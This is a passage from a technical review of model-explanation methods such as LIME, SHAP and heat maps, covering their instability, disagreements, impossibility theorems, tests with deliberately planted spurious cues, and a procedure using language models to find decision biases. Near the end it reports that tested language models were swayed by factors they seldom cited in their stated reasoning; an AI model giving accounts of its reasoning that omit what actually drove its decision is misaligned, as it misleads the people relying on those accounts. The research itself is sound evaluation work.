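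They found that the choice of scalarizer affects which parts of the input rank as important. Rankings based on log-probability clearly differed from those based on text alone. The rankings from two of the text-only scalarizers had a correlation of 0.75 when a small model summarised news articles and 0.83 when another answered questions (1 would mean the same order). One of the two was BERTScore, which uses a language model to match the words of two texts by meaning.

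In a survey of 88 machine-learning practitioners, significantly more respondents thought the BERTScore explanations reflected how the model wrote its summary than thought the log-probability explanations did. This is evidence about which explanations people find convincing, but the respondents had no way to check which was more accurate.

When the tester already suspects a cue, avoiding free text is often simpler. Repeating a prompt many times and allowing only "approve" or "reject" gives a proportion that is easy to interpret, but it ignores everything else the model might have said.

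### How far the scores move

LIME and KernelSHAP usually draw their perturbed inputs at random, so a second run on the same model and input can give different scores. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) compares this noise with the effect of replacing the exact values of a numerical column with ranges (43 might become "40 to 49"). Rerunning LIME with another random seed changed its ranking of the features more than this replacement did, although the paper notes that it measured the two effects slightly differently. SHAP's scores varied 2.5 to 4.6 times less between runs than LIME's.

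SHAP was also 3 to 14 times more sensitive to the switch to ranges. The switch changed the predicted class for at most 5.8% of inputs, but for up to 94% of inputs the SHAP scores changed substantially while the class stayed the same. A tester who reran SHAP several times would get consistent scores and might not suspect that they depended on how a column was coded.

The noise from sampling is at least easy to measure. *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (2026) runs each method 50 times on every input and treats a feature's score as a distribution. If the distributions for two features overlap heavily, their order in any single run means little.

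Language models add randomness of their own because they usually sample each word from a probability distribution. Naudot and colleagues show that this breaks the rule that Shapley values add up to the difference between the model's output and the baseline output. For any order of revealing the features, the sum adds the output for each intermediate subset once and subtracts it once. These terms cancel only if the model gives the same answer both times. Storing the first answer for each subset and reusing it restores the sum, but it also makes the model look less random than it is in use. Averaging several answers per subset gives steadier scores but takes more queries.

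More queries reduce sampling noise, but they don't remove the scores' dependence on the width of LIME's neighbourhood. For the gated model, suppose LIME gives the X-ray with both features a weight of 1, each X-ray with one feature 1/4, and the X-ray with neither 1/16. The linear fit then gives the finding 0.72 and the tag 0.32, instead of 0.6 and 0.2. As the width shrinks further, the scores approach 0.8 and 0.4, so the tag's score can nearly double even though the model, the input and the four outputs stay the same. For the additive model, the scores are 0.6 and 0.2 at any width. *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016) reports more generally that replacing LIME's weights with those of KernelSHAP significantly changes how non-linear effects are divided among the features.

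The baseline matters as much, so a score reported without it is incomplete. If the tester compares the X-ray that has both features with one that has the finding but no tag, the finding gets zero and the tag gets 0.4 in the gated model and 0.2 in the additive one. This baseline distinguishes the two models, which the empty X-ray could not do. The tag's score also now measures something different, the tag's effect for a patient who has the finding.

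Angdembay (2026), in *How Reliable Are Explanations of Language Models That Detect Insider Threats?*, found that explanations based on a model's internal features also depended on a reference that someone had to choose. The models flag suspicious days in simulated workplace logs, and the explanations list features that are more active on days of misuse than on other workers' days. Changing the comparison group replaced much of the list. These features are patterns in the model's activations, so the result is only a parallel to LIME and SHAP.

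Rankings can also shift when the model barely changes. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete when features are strongly correlated. It also reports a small test on ten copies of DistilBERT, a compact language model, with slight random noise added to their attention weights. Among 59 pairs of neighbouring tokens, 88% swapped places in the ranking more than 10% of the time, and "extremely" and "poor" swapped about half the time. The test ranked tokens by attention, an internal quantity, so the figures don't carry over directly to LIME or SHAP, but they suggest that explanations may need redoing after even a minor model update.

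### When methods disagree

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who use these tools at work. Of these, 22 usually run several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had seen the methods disagree. One had two explanations of a loan denial that disagreed on whether a bankruptcy counted towards the denial or against it.

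The researchers then measured disagreement between six methods. Only LIME and KernelSHAP work on a black box, and the other four use gradients. They ran the sampling methods until the scores settled or used far more samples than usual, so random noise explains little of what they found:

- For a small network that sorted news by topic, they compared the eleven highest-ranked words. For most pairs of methods, fewer than 10% of these words held the same position in both rankings. That is a harsh test, since moving every word down one place would score zero. The correlation between whole rankings was 0.4 to 0.6 for LIME with the other methods and 0.2 to 0.4 for KernelSHAP.
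- For a network that predicted a defendant's risk of reoffending from seven facts, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had a negative correlation on several defendants, meaning that their rankings ran in roughly opposite directions. Agreement on the top five facts looked better, but two random choices of five facts out of seven already agree on 71% on average.
- For photographs divided into regions, LIME and KernelSHAP shared 95% of their top regions and their rankings had a correlation of 0.90. The regions came from outlines of objects, which may have left few of them to rank.

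In *Rethinking Explainer Trust*, Somani and Prasad report less agreement on images between LIME and Grad-CAM, a white-box method that uses a network's gradients to highlight regions. They divided the area that both methods highlighted by the area that at least one highlighted, and the result was often below 0.4. For two regions of equal size, a result of 0.4 means that 57% of each region overlaps the other.

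Some of this disagreement arises even when both methods are correct. Suppose a model's output rises in a straight line with income, and an applicant has exactly the average income. A gradient method scores income by the slope of the line and may rank it first. SHAP, with the average as its baseline, gives income a score of zero because this applicant's income doesn't move the output away from the baseline. A tester looking for a spurious cue therefore has to know whether a score measures the model's sensitivity to a feature or the feature's contribution relative to a baseline.

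In practice, people seldom work out which of two conflicting explanations to trust. Krishna and colleagues showed users pairs of conflicting explanations and asked how they would choose between them. In 86% of responses, users either relied on an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or effectively didn't know.

LIME and KernelSHAP give the same scores when the features don't interact, provided that both methods use the same replacements, take enough samples and keep every feature in the surrogate. If the scores differ under those conditions, as they do for the gated model at a narrow width, some of the features must interact. The tester can then use the individual outputs to compare the suspected cue's effect with and without each of the other features.

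## What a feature score does and does not establish about the model

Many users of SHAP read only the scores, not the individual outputs, and take a score near zero to mean that changing the feature would not change the output. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) examine whether that inference is reliable. They cite a 2021 medical paper in which Ruishan Liu and colleagues took Shapley values close to zero as a sign that certain entry rules for cancer trials had no effect on the hazard ratio, a measure of patients' survival.

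### The tester's question as a hypothesis test

Suppose a tester wants to know whether a model's output for an input x changes when feature j moves by up to δ and the other features stay the same. The null hypothesis is that the output does not change, and the alternative is that it changes by at least ε, the smallest change the tester cares about. The tester sees only the feature scores and needs a rule for choosing between the hypotheses, such as "report a change if the score is above 0.1 or below −0.1". The rule may also involve chance.

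Two probabilities describe how good the rule is. Specificity is the probability of reporting no change when the output doesn't change, and sensitivity is the probability of reporting a change when it does. Both are for the model on which the rule performs worst. A tester who always reports a change has a sensitivity of 1 and a specificity of 0, and one who flips a coin has 0.5 for both. Any tester who ignores the scores and reports a change with a fixed probability has a specificity of 1 − sensitivity, which is what Bilodeau and colleagues mean by random guessing.

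Their theorem covers scoring methods with two properties:

- Completeness: the scores add up to the model's output for x minus its average output over the baseline.
- Linearity: if the model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, then each feature gets the score it would get if its own function were the whole model.

SHAP has both properties. So, under mild conditions, does Integrated Gradients, a white-box method that adds up the model's gradients along a straight line from the baseline to the input. For any complete and linear method, and any rule that uses only its scores, the theorem states that

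specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

In the worst case, then, the tester does no better than someone who never looked at the scores.

### Four models and two scores

A model with a single feature is enough to show why. Let x be 0.1 and let the baseline be uniform between −1 and 1. With only one feature, completeness fixes the score as f(0.1) minus the average of f over that range. The tester asks whether the output changes when the feature moves by up to 0.2, to any value from −0.1 to 0.3.

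| Model | Output from −0.1 to 0.3 | Output elsewhere | Output at 0.1 | Average output | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | −1.25 | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| B | 10(x − 0.1) | 10(x − 0.1) | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 10(x − 0.1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Model A outputs −1.25 over 80% of the range and 0 over the rest, so its average is −1. Model B is a straight line, so its average is its value in the middle of the range, 10 × (0 − 0.1) = −1. Both get a score of 1, but small changes to the feature don't change model A's output, while raising the feature from 0.1 to 0.2 raises model B's output by 1. Models C and D both score 0, although C's output never depends on the feature and D is as steep as B near x.

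Take any rule, and let p be the probability that it reports a change when the score is 1. That report is wrong for model A, so the specificity is at most 1 − p. It is right for model B, so the sensitivity is at most p. The two therefore can't add up to more than 1, and changing p raises one bound only by lowering the other by the same amount.

The general proof follows the same plan. For any behaviour near x and any score, Bilodeau and colleagues construct a model with both by adjusting the function outside the neighbourhood until its average produces that score. Linearity lets them do this for one feature at a time in a larger model.

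Models A and D have jumps only to keep the arithmetic simple, and steep ramps can replace them. If each ramp is 0.1 wide and lies just outside the neighbourhood, model A keeps its score of 1 when its outer value is changed to −1.33, and model D needs no adjustment because its two ramps cancel. Many ordinary neural networks compute functions made of straight pieces like these.

The sign of a score is also an unreliable guide to whether raising the feature would raise the output. If model A sloped downwards near x, with an output of −10(x − 0.1) from −0.1 to 0.3, its score would still be 1. Someone advising a rejected loan applicant could read the positive score as a reason to raise the feature, which would lower the output. Bilodeau and colleagues show that such errors don't require contrived models. They take the functions axⁿ − x, with n fixed and a drawn from a normal distribution. For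 a suitable baseline, the sign of the score disagrees with the direction of the slope at x = 1 for more than a quarter of these functions.

### Features that are either present or absent

The theorem assumes that a feature can vary continuously. Its proof would extend to features with more than a few distinct values, but not directly to a word or image patch that the tester either keeps or removes. The theorem also doesn't cover the cancer example, because a trial's entry rule is either in force or not.

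Shapley values can mislead for such features too. Suppose a model gives a loan application an approval probability of 0.3 if the applicant has no guarantor and did not attend a certain school. The probability is 0.5 with the school alone, 0.9 with a guarantor alone and 0.7 with both. When an applicant with both is compared to one with neither, the school adds 0.2 if it is included before the guarantor and subtracts 0.2 if it is included after. The school's Shapley value is the average of these two contributions, which is zero, even though adding or removing the school changes the output for every applicant.

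The opposite error is also possible. Another model might flag applicants who attended the school for extra checks, unless they have both a guarantor and a steady job. An applicant with all three features is not flagged, and would not be flagged without the school either. If all eight combinations of the features are equally common in the baseline, the school still gets a score of 0.21 for this applicant, while the guarantor and the job get −0.29 each.

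*A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that, with any number of yes-or-no features, irrelevant features can get higher Shapley values than relevant ones. It counts a feature as relevant if the feature belongs to some set of feature values that is enough to determine the prediction but would not be if any value were removed. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) describes a small decision tree in which the feature with the largest absolute Shapley value is irrelevant to the prediction.

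The school's score of 0.21 still reflects the model's use of the school for other applicants. With marginal filling and an exact calculation, a feature that the model ignores everywhere gets a Shapley value of zero. A non-zero value therefore establishes that the feature affects the output for at least some combination of the other features, though perhaps not one close to x. But a feature can affect the output and still get a Shapley value of zero, as the first loan model shows.

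A non-zero score also does not establish a spurious correlation. Suppose a scanner makes some X-rays brighter than others at random, and a model corrects for this by subtracting the brightness of an empty corner from the brightness of the bone. The corner has no connection to the disease in the training data, but the model needs it to read the bone accurately. Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor variable. *Explainable AI needs formalization* lists LIME, SHAP and Integrated Gradients among the methods that give suppressors non-zero scores. Those scores correctly reflect the model's use of the feature, but if a tester mistook the corner for a spurious cue and had it removed, the diagnoses would get worse.

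### Trained networks

A worst-case theorem doesn't show how often the scores mislead in practice, so Bilodeau and colleagues also tested networks trained in the usual way. They used five tabular datasets (the origin of wines, credit approvals, chess outcomes, the location of proteins in *E. coli* and the age of abalone) and three image datasets (handwritten digits, clothing and small photographs). For each dataset, they trained ten networks from different random starting points and explained the outputs for 20 test examples.

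To measure how the networks responded to a feature, they made 20 copies of each example, shifting that feature by up to 10% of its range in either direction. A network counted as sensitive to the feature if its output varied more than it did for 80% of a comparison set of shifted examples. The second task was to determine whether raising the feature led to a higher average output than lowering it. They then tried to answer both questions from the feature scores, using 40 thresholds, and drew ROC curves, which plot the share of real effects detected against the share of false alarms as the threshold moves. Random guessing gives a diagonal line.

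SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to chance in almost every experiment. On the tabular data, plain gradients, SmoothGrad (which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input) and LIME sometimes did much better. These three methods use only the model's behaviour near x. On images, all the methods were close to chance. The researchers suspect that the networks trained on tabular data were simpler, which would make their gradients a better guide to their behaviour. Results were similar when the shifts ranged from 1% to 50% of a feature's range.

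The tabular results are strong evidence against using SHAP for these two questions. The image results are less relevant to a search for a feature such as a hospital tag, because each feature was a single pixel and removing a tag changes hundreds of pixels together. SHAP's image scores were also approximations, calculated by blocking out groups of pixels. LIME's better results may not apply to the version testers use on text, which switches features on and off, because the version in these experiments added small random amounts to them instead. All of the networks were small.

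### How far the theorem reaches

SHAP correctly identifies the behaviour of a linear model, so the theorem has to assume a richer class of models. The class only needs to include functions that are piecewise linear outside the neighbourhood, which neural networks of reasonable size can represent. Limiting how steep the functions can be does not remove the problem for SHAP. The proof covers the marginal version of SHAP. Bilodeau and colleagues expect a similar result for the conditional version but leave it to future work. The theorem doesn't apply to LIME and RISE because they are not complete.

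It also doesn't show that direct queries fail. A tester who runs models A and B at 0.2 gets 0 from one and 1 from the other, a difference the scores don't show. If a model's output can't change too steeply, enough queries near x will detect any change of a given size with high probability. Gradients also distinguish the two models, since the gradient at x is 0 for A and 10 for B. A black-box tester can estimate a gradient by changing the feature slightly. But the gradient at 0.1 doesn't show that model A's output drops once the feature passes 0.3.

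The tester can answer their question exactly with a SHAP score if the baseline differs from x only in the cue, as with the two X-rays that differed only in the tag. But they could get the same number without SHAP by querying the model on x and the baseline and subtracting one output from the other.

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, ask more broadly how far an explanation narrows down which function a model computes. From all the functions the model might be, they keep those with the observed output at x, and then only those that would also get the same explanation. An explanation is informative if this second step makes the set less flexible. They measure flexibility by Rademacher complexity, which is how well the best function in the set can match random labels on random inputs.

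If the model could be any differentiable function, knowing its gradient at x does not reduce how well the remaining candidates can match random labels. The gradient rules out many functions, but those that remain can have the right slope at x and bend away immediately. The same is true of SHAP scores for decision trees of unlimited depth, even though those scores depend on outputs far from x. The scores at x depend only on the model's average output and on its outputs for inputs that share at least one feature value with x. A deep tree can put any other input in a box too small to contain any of the inputs that share a value with x, give it any label, and leave the scores unchanged.

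SHAP becomes informative for trees with a fixed maximum depth, and gradients become informative for functions whose slope is limited and changes slowly. A developer could also vouch that the explanation stays nearly the same within a stated distance of x. Without such limits on the model or an assurance from the developer, Günther and colleagues regard current explanations of single outputs as meaningless, and they doubt that such explanations could satisfy the right to an explanation in Article 86 of the European Union's AI Act.

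A feature score can still be informative about the model. Training doesn't pick functions at random, and the local methods' success on some of the tabular data in the experiments above suggests that real networks are often smoother than the worst cases the theory covers. But if a score is only as reliable as the assumption that the model is simple near x, a black-box tester has to check that assumption, which takes more queries.

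### The same outputs from different computations

Even an accurate list of the inputs that matter would not show how the model uses them, as with the snow behind the wolves. *Signal or noise?*, a study of networks that read electrocardiograms, makes the same point about the T-wave, the bump that follows each heartbeat's main spike. If a heat map highlights the T-wave, the network could be using the wave's height, its shape or the QT interval, which ends where the T-wave does.

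Some researchers want feature scores not to depend on a model's internal computation. *Achieving descriptive accuracy in explanations via argumentation* discusses implementation invariance, Mukund Sundararajan and colleagues' name for the requirement that two networks with the same output for every input should get the same scores. This requirement makes sense if the purpose is to divide credit among the inputs, but it also means that the scores can't distinguish between two ways of computing the same function.

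*Signal or noise?* cites this requirement when it criticises heat maps for differing between networks trained on the same data from different random seeds. The maps' average correlation was only 0.52. The networks all had high accuracy, but that doesn't guarantee the same output for every recording, so the maps may have differed because the networks themselves differed.

A tester never has every output. If a model returns 0, 1 and 2 for inputs of 0, 1 and 2, it could be returning its input unchanged, or it could be computing x + x(x − 1)(x − 2), which gives the same three outputs but returns 9 for an input of 3. Another query would distinguish these two functions, but infinitely many others would still fit the results. A language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has about 10⁴⁷ possible ten-token prompts, far more than any tester can try.

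In practice, people choose the simplest computation that fits, or the one they would use themselves. That choice can be wrong even for arithmetic. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) describes a small transformer that learned modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as on a clock. A person would add the numbers and carry, but the network had learned a method based on Fourier transforms, which represent numbers as combinations of waves. Both methods give the same correct answers, and researchers understood the network's method only in retrospect.

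Sharkey and colleagues distinguish between asking why a model made a particular decision, which led to methods like LIME and SHAP, and asking how it solves a whole class of problems. Understanding a network's decisions, in their sense, means knowing enough about its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve some other practical goal with it. Two X-ray models might both change their diagnosis when a tester adds a hospital's metal tag to a corner of the image, one because it reads the initials on the tag and the other because it responds to any bright metal there. The test gives the same result for both, and so would a feature score for the corner. But if a new hospital started using a blank metal marker in that corner, only the second model would respond to it.

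*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares two networks that differ internally but produce effectively identical outputs. Each takes a pixel's position and returns its colour, so running it on every position draws a picture, in this case a skull. One network came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures by choosing the ones they liked. The researchers trained the other by standard methods to reproduce that picture.

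Because the picture contains the output for every pixel position, no choice of test pixels would reveal a meaningful difference between the two networks. Internally, the Picbreeder network represents the skull as symmetrical from an early layer, while the trained network seems to build the two halves separately until the final layer. Changing single weights in the Picbreeder network can alter the height of the mouth or make the skull wink, but such changes only distort the picture in the trained network.

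Kumar and colleagues think that large language models may be similarly disorganised. As evidence, they report that GPT-3, a language model from 2020, correctly added up 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers in all three trials but got 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese wrong every time. They infer that the model used different procedures for different objects. Three trials of each prompt are little evidence, and the inference also has the difficulty that their skulls illustrate, because a single unreliable procedure that some words disrupt could produce the same answers.

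### When behaviour is enough

Kumar and colleagues raise the objection that if the skull looks right, it doesn't matter how the network draws it. They answer that the internal structure affects what a network can go on to learn or create, as the changes to single weights suggest. This matters much more to someone who plans to train the network further than to someone who only wants the picture.

For some decisions, it is enough to know how the model behaves on a known range of inputs. A loan form with five yes-or-no questions has 32 possible sets of answers. A tester can run the model on all of them, several times each if its output varies, and find out when each answer affects the decision. A feature score or a description of the model's internals would add nothing to that as long as the form and the model stay the same.

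A tester may need even less evidence to reject a model. If changing only the applicant's name repeatedly turns approvals into refusals, the lender has a reason not to use the model, whatever the model computes from the name. DeGrave and colleagues produced this kind of evidence by swapping X-ray markers. Clearing a model is harder, because a cue that had no effect on the tested inputs may still affect the model's output on others.

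Black-box testing is harder when the range of inputs changes. A clinic with one scanner and one style of metal tag can add and remove the tag on a large sample of its own X-rays and learn most of what it needs to know about how the tag affects the model's predictions for its patients. If the clinic starts accepting images from a hospital whose markers have no initials, it has to test again, because its earlier results are consistent with both a model that responds to the initials and one that responds to the metal.

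## Finding a cue that nobody has named

If a clinic suspects that its model relies on the metal tags in its X-rays, it can edit the images to add or remove the tags and usually settle the question with a few hundred queries. Finding out whether a model relies on anything it shouldn't is much harder, because a tester can't design an edit to test for a cue they haven't thought of.

Explanation tools are supposed to suggest what to test. DeGrave and colleagues swapped the side markers on X-rays because heat maps had repeatedly highlighted them. That is one success, and researchers publish successes more readily than searches that found nothing. To measure how often the tools miss a cue, researchers have to know in advance which cue the model uses.

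### Planting a cue and hiding it from the tester

Adebayo and colleagues deliberately trained faulty networks to estimate a child's stage of development from a hand X-ray, grade arthritis from a knee X-ray, and identify dog breeds. In each task they added a cue to the training images of one class: a tag reading "MGH", a pattern of vertical stripes, or a blurred background. For example, they added the tag to the hand X-rays of children who had not reached puberty.

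They then checked that each model had learned the cue, using the score described earlier, which is the share of other images that switch to the cue's class when someone adds the cue. A model counted as faulty if it scored above 0.85 and as clean if it scored below 0.1 for all three cues and every class. These cut-offs leave out models that rely on a cue only some of the time, and such models may well be the usual case outside the laboratory.

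The researchers made heat maps for both kinds of model and compared them using the structural similarity index, which is 1 for identical images. By their rule of thumb, 0.2 to 0.4 is weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 is moderate and anything above 0.75 is high. They made three comparisons:

- **Known cue.** They compared the faulty model's map of an image that has the cue with an ideal map that highlights only the cue. A high value means that a tester who looks at the right image will see the problem.
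- **Unknown cue.** They compared the faulty model's map of an image without the cue with a clean model's map of the same image. A high value is bad, because the faulty model looks normal.
- **False alarm.** They compared the two models' maps of an image that has the cue. A high value is bad here too, because the clean model looks as guilty as the faulty one.

The ranges below cover all three tasks and three of the four heat-map methods (plain gradients, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients).

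| Comparison | Tag | Blur |
|---|---|---|
| Known cue | 0.47–0.79 | 0.13–0.31 |
| Unknown cue | 0.32–0.42 | 0.22–0.38 |
| False alarm | 0.45–0.68 | 0.33–0.56 |

The maps highlight a tag fairly well, but they barely highlight a blurred background, even when the tester knows to look for it. Clean models' maps also highlighted the tag, although those models did not use it. These maps' similarity to the ideal map of the cue was above 0.4 in every task. Guided backpropagation, the fourth method, had the best known-cue values for the tag (0.76 to 0.88), but its maps also looked much the same whether or not the model was faulty.

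For an unknown tag, the similarity was 0.32 to 0.42, which is weak on the researchers' own scale, so the faulty models' maps differed from the clean models' maps even on images without a tag. Adebayo and colleagues still conclude that the maps don't reveal an unknown cue. They are probably right, but the similarity values are not the best argument for it. A better argument is that a tester normally has no clean model for comparison. Even with one, a difference between two maps doesn't identify a hospital tag as the cause, because networks trained on the same data from different random seeds can also produce quite different maps, as happened in the study of electrocardiograms.

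Adebayo and colleagues tested two other kinds of explanation. One is concept activation, which starts from examples that a person supplies. To test for tags, the tester collects images with tags, finds the direction in the network's activations that separates them from other images, and measures how the output for a class changes along that direction. This method detected reliance on the tag and the stripes but not on the blur. It succeeded only when the tester tested for the cue itself, since the scores for anatomical concepts such as the wrist gave no sign that the model relied on a tag.

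The other method ranks the training images by how much each one affects the model's error on a chosen test image. If the test image has a tag, a faulty model's top-ranked training images include more tagged ones. The tester still has to choose a tagged image and notice what the top-ranked images have in common.

All of these methods need the model's internals. The four heat-map methods failed even though they use gradients, so this kind of failure isn't limited to black-box tools. The experiment didn't include LIME or SHAP, but the main difficulty applies to them too, because an explanation of an image without a tag can't highlight the tag.

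### What people did with the explanations

The same researchers asked 200 people to judge models that name dog breeds. About half had trained a machine-learning model before. Some participants were warned about possible spurious cues and the others were not. Participants saw the model's predictions, most of them with one kind of explanation, and rated how likely they were to recommend the model for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The median ratings were:

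| Explanation | Unwarned, clean model | Unwarned, faulty model | Warned, clean model | Warned, faulty model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad heat map | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept activation | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Ranked training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

No explanation led unwarned participants to reject the faulty model. Among warned participants, only concept activation brought the median rating below the scale's midpoint, and only for visible cues.

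The explanations had some effect. Unwarned participants gave the faulty model a median rating of 4 without an explanation and 3 with one. With heat maps or concept activation, they also rated it a point below the clean model. But a shift from "probably" to "not sure" isn't enough for a hospital deciding whether to use a model. Medians on a five-point scale are also crude. Warned participants who saw no explanation rated the faulty model above the clean one, probably because of noise or because the faulty model's predictions looked good.

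The students in the husky experiment did much better, but snow was an easy cue to notice.

### Information that people can't see

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, object that the similarity measures are hard to interpret. They made perfect heat maps for a toy task with hearts and ovals, in which a stripe was the cue. When they replaced these maps with random noise, the known-cue measure fell only from 1.000 to 0.965. Because it barely separated perfect explanations from noise, it can't support strong conclusions about real ones. Adebayo and colleagues had found almost no similarity between random images, so the index probably depends heavily on how the maps are scaled.

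Their alternative replaces the human viewer with a classifier:

1. Plant a cue in a dataset, and train 100 models that rely on it and 100 that don't.
2. Generate explanations from 70 models of each kind, and train a classifier to tell from an explanation which kind of model produced it.
3. Test the classifier on explanations from the remaining 30 models of each kind. Its accuracy is the Explainer Divergence Score, and guessing gives 0.5.

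The perfect heat maps in the toy task scored 0.823 and the noise scored 0.512. The perfect maps scored below 1 because a faulty model's map should look normal for some images, such as those from another class without the cue.

The researchers then tested real explanations on two collections of computer-generated shapes, using a small square, a stripe or noise over the whole image as the cue. On the flat shapes of dSprites, heat maps from Integrated Gradients scored 0.72 to 0.83 and rankings of training images scored 0.80 to 0.89. On the solid shapes of 3dshapes, heat maps scored 0.99 to 1.00. Methods that extract concepts from the activations scored lowest on both, at 0.57 to 0.74.

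Heat maps look unremarkable to a person when the image has no cue and belongs to a class that the cue never accompanied. From these heat maps, the classifier still identified the faulty models at least 98% of the time on 3dshapes. On dSprites, its accuracy was 59% to 69%. Learning a cue for one class apparently changes how a network processes images from other classes.

This is good evidence that explanations contain more information than people get from them. It is much weaker evidence that they can reveal an unknown cue, despite the paper's subtitle, because the classifier learned from 70 labelled models with the same planted cue. A tester who could train those models would already know what to look for. Training the classifier on models with stripes and squares and then testing it on models with blur would be closer to the practical problem. Even a successful classifier would detect only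 that something was wrong, and someone would still have to identify the cue.

### Sorting heat maps into groups

In a 2019 paper, Sebastian Lapuschkin and colleagues found a cue they had not named in advance. They examined an image classifier that recognised horses well on a standard collection of photographs. They computed a heat map for every horse picture, shrank the maps to a common size and used a clustering algorithm to group similar ones. In some groups, the maps highlighted horses and riders. In others, they highlighted a strip near the edge of the picture, where a copyright tag from a horse-photography archive appeared. About a fifth of the horse pictures had such a tag. When the researchers pasted the tag onto a picture of a car, the classifier labelled the car a horse.

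Grouping the maps lets a person inspect a handful of groups instead of hundreds of individual maps, and a strategy that the model uses a lot tends to form its own group. The tag was easier to find because it was usually in a similar place. A blurred background would not produce a compact highlighted area, and a cue that appeared in only two or three pictures would not form a group.

The heat maps also required access to the classifier's internals, because the method traces the output back through the model layer by layer. A black-box tester could cluster RISE maps instead, but each map takes 4,000 queries, so a thousand pictures would take four million.

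A related method cuts images into segments and clusters them to find candidate concepts. When Adebayo and colleagues tried its segmentation step on their planted cues, it isolated the tag in only 25% of the examples and was ineffective for the stripes and the blur.

### Rare cues and false alarms

All of these methods assume that the cue appears somewhere in the tester's images. Suppose a cue appears in 1 of every 10,000 inputs. The probability that a random sample of n inputs doesn't contain it is 0.9999ⁿ. To reduce that probability to 5%, n has to satisfy

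n = ln(0.05) / ln(0.9999) ≈ 29,956,

or about 30,000 inputs for a 95% chance of seeing the cue once. With 10,000 inputs, the chance is only 63%.

A single appearance of a cue is seldom enough to identify it, because one odd output among 30,000 doesn't stand out. If the cue occurs in one of every 10,000 inputs, a tester who wanted about 20 examples to compare would need 200,000 inputs. Someone who already suspected the cue could learn more from 200 queries by running 100 ordinary inputs with and without it. Rare cues can still matter, since a lender with a million applications a year would see this one about 100 times.

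A tester can list many candidate cues and test each one, but this can produce many false alarms. A test at the 5% significance level flags 5% of harmless candidates, so 10,000 harmless candidates produce about 500 false alarms. If the list also contains 20 real cues and the test detects 80% of them, the tester gets 16 real cues among 516 flagged candidates, and about 97% of the flagged candidates are false alarms.

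The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests. For 10,000 candidates, the threshold falls from 0.05 to 0.000005, which limits the chance of even one false alarm to 5%. The correction also reduces statistical power, the probability of detecting a real effect. A test with 80% power at the 5% level has about 4% power at the corrected level with the same number of inputs. It would probably find at most one of the 20 real cues. Restoring 80% power takes about 3.7 times as many inputs for each candidate.

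The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure accepts some false alarms in exchange for more power. The tester sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest k for which the k-th p-value is at most k/10,000 × 0.05, and counts the first k candidates as findings. If there are 100 findings, the cut-off is 0.0005, which is 100 times Bonferroni's. On average, at most 5% of the findings should be false if the tests are independent or related only in certain ways.

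Repeating the test on new data is another good way to remove false alarms. Of the 500 above, about 25 would pass a second test at the 5% level and one or two would pass a third. Later rounds need far fewer tests because they cover only the candidates that passed the previous round, but each round also loses some real cues.

Statistical corrections and repeated tests don't fix flawed edits. If adding a cue also makes a text longer, and the model responds to length, the tester will find a real effect that passes every correction and repeat, but will attribute it to the added cue instead of to length.

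### Letting a language model propose the cues

Shorter lists need weaker corrections, so it pays to test only plausible candidates. Several groups now ask a language model to suggest them. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, built a procedure that needs only the target model's text outputs:

1. Sort the inputs for a task, such as loan applications, into ten groups of similar texts, and show three from each group to a language model. This proposer lists concepts that might affect the decision and describes how to add or remove each one. It doesn't see any of the target's decisions.
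2. Have another model write two versions of each test input, one with the concept and one without it. A third model checks the pairs and discards concepts whose edits change something else as well. This check removed 42% of the candidates.
3. Run the target on both versions and count the pairs in which the decision differs.
4. Test whether those differences favour one version, with a Bonferroni correction for the number of concepts. Add inputs in stages, and stop early when the evidence is already strong or a concept has almost no chance of reaching significance. Early stopping saved about a third of the queries.

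The last step uses McNemar's test, which counts only the pairs whose two versions get different decisions. Suppose a tester runs 1,000 pairs, and the model approves only the version with the concept in 120 of them and only the version without it in 80. The concept raises the approval rate by 4 percentage points. The test statistic is (120 − 80)² / (120 + 80) = 8, which corresponds to a p-value of about 0.005. That would be convincing if the tester had tried only one concept, but with 100 concepts the threshold is 0.0005, so the procedure would not report this concept.

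The researchers calculated that with 1,600 pairs, a fifth of which have different decisions, the smallest effect the test can detect 80% of the time is 3.1 points at the 5% level and 4.8 points at a threshold of 0.0005. They tested between 30 and 190 concepts per model, so the test could easily miss smaller effects.

The researchers applied the procedure to seven language models that decided on job candidates, loans and university applications. They reported 52 effects, ranging from 1.5 to 6.0 points, that the models seldom cited in their stated reasoning. Most concerned gender or race, which earlier researchers had tested by hand. In every such case, the model favoured women or minority applicants, though the researchers caution that confounding in the inputs may affect the direction. The procedure also found cues that were not on the usual lists. QwQ-32B favoured Spanish-speaking job candidates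 by 4.0 points, although the job description didn't mention languages. Two Gemma models favoured formally written loan applications by 3.3 and 4.4 points.

Only 35 of the 52 effects have a 95% confidence interval that excludes zero, which seems to contradict the strict significance test. This is probably because the intervals come from a formula for two independent samples, which ignores the pairing of the inputs and makes the intervals too wide.

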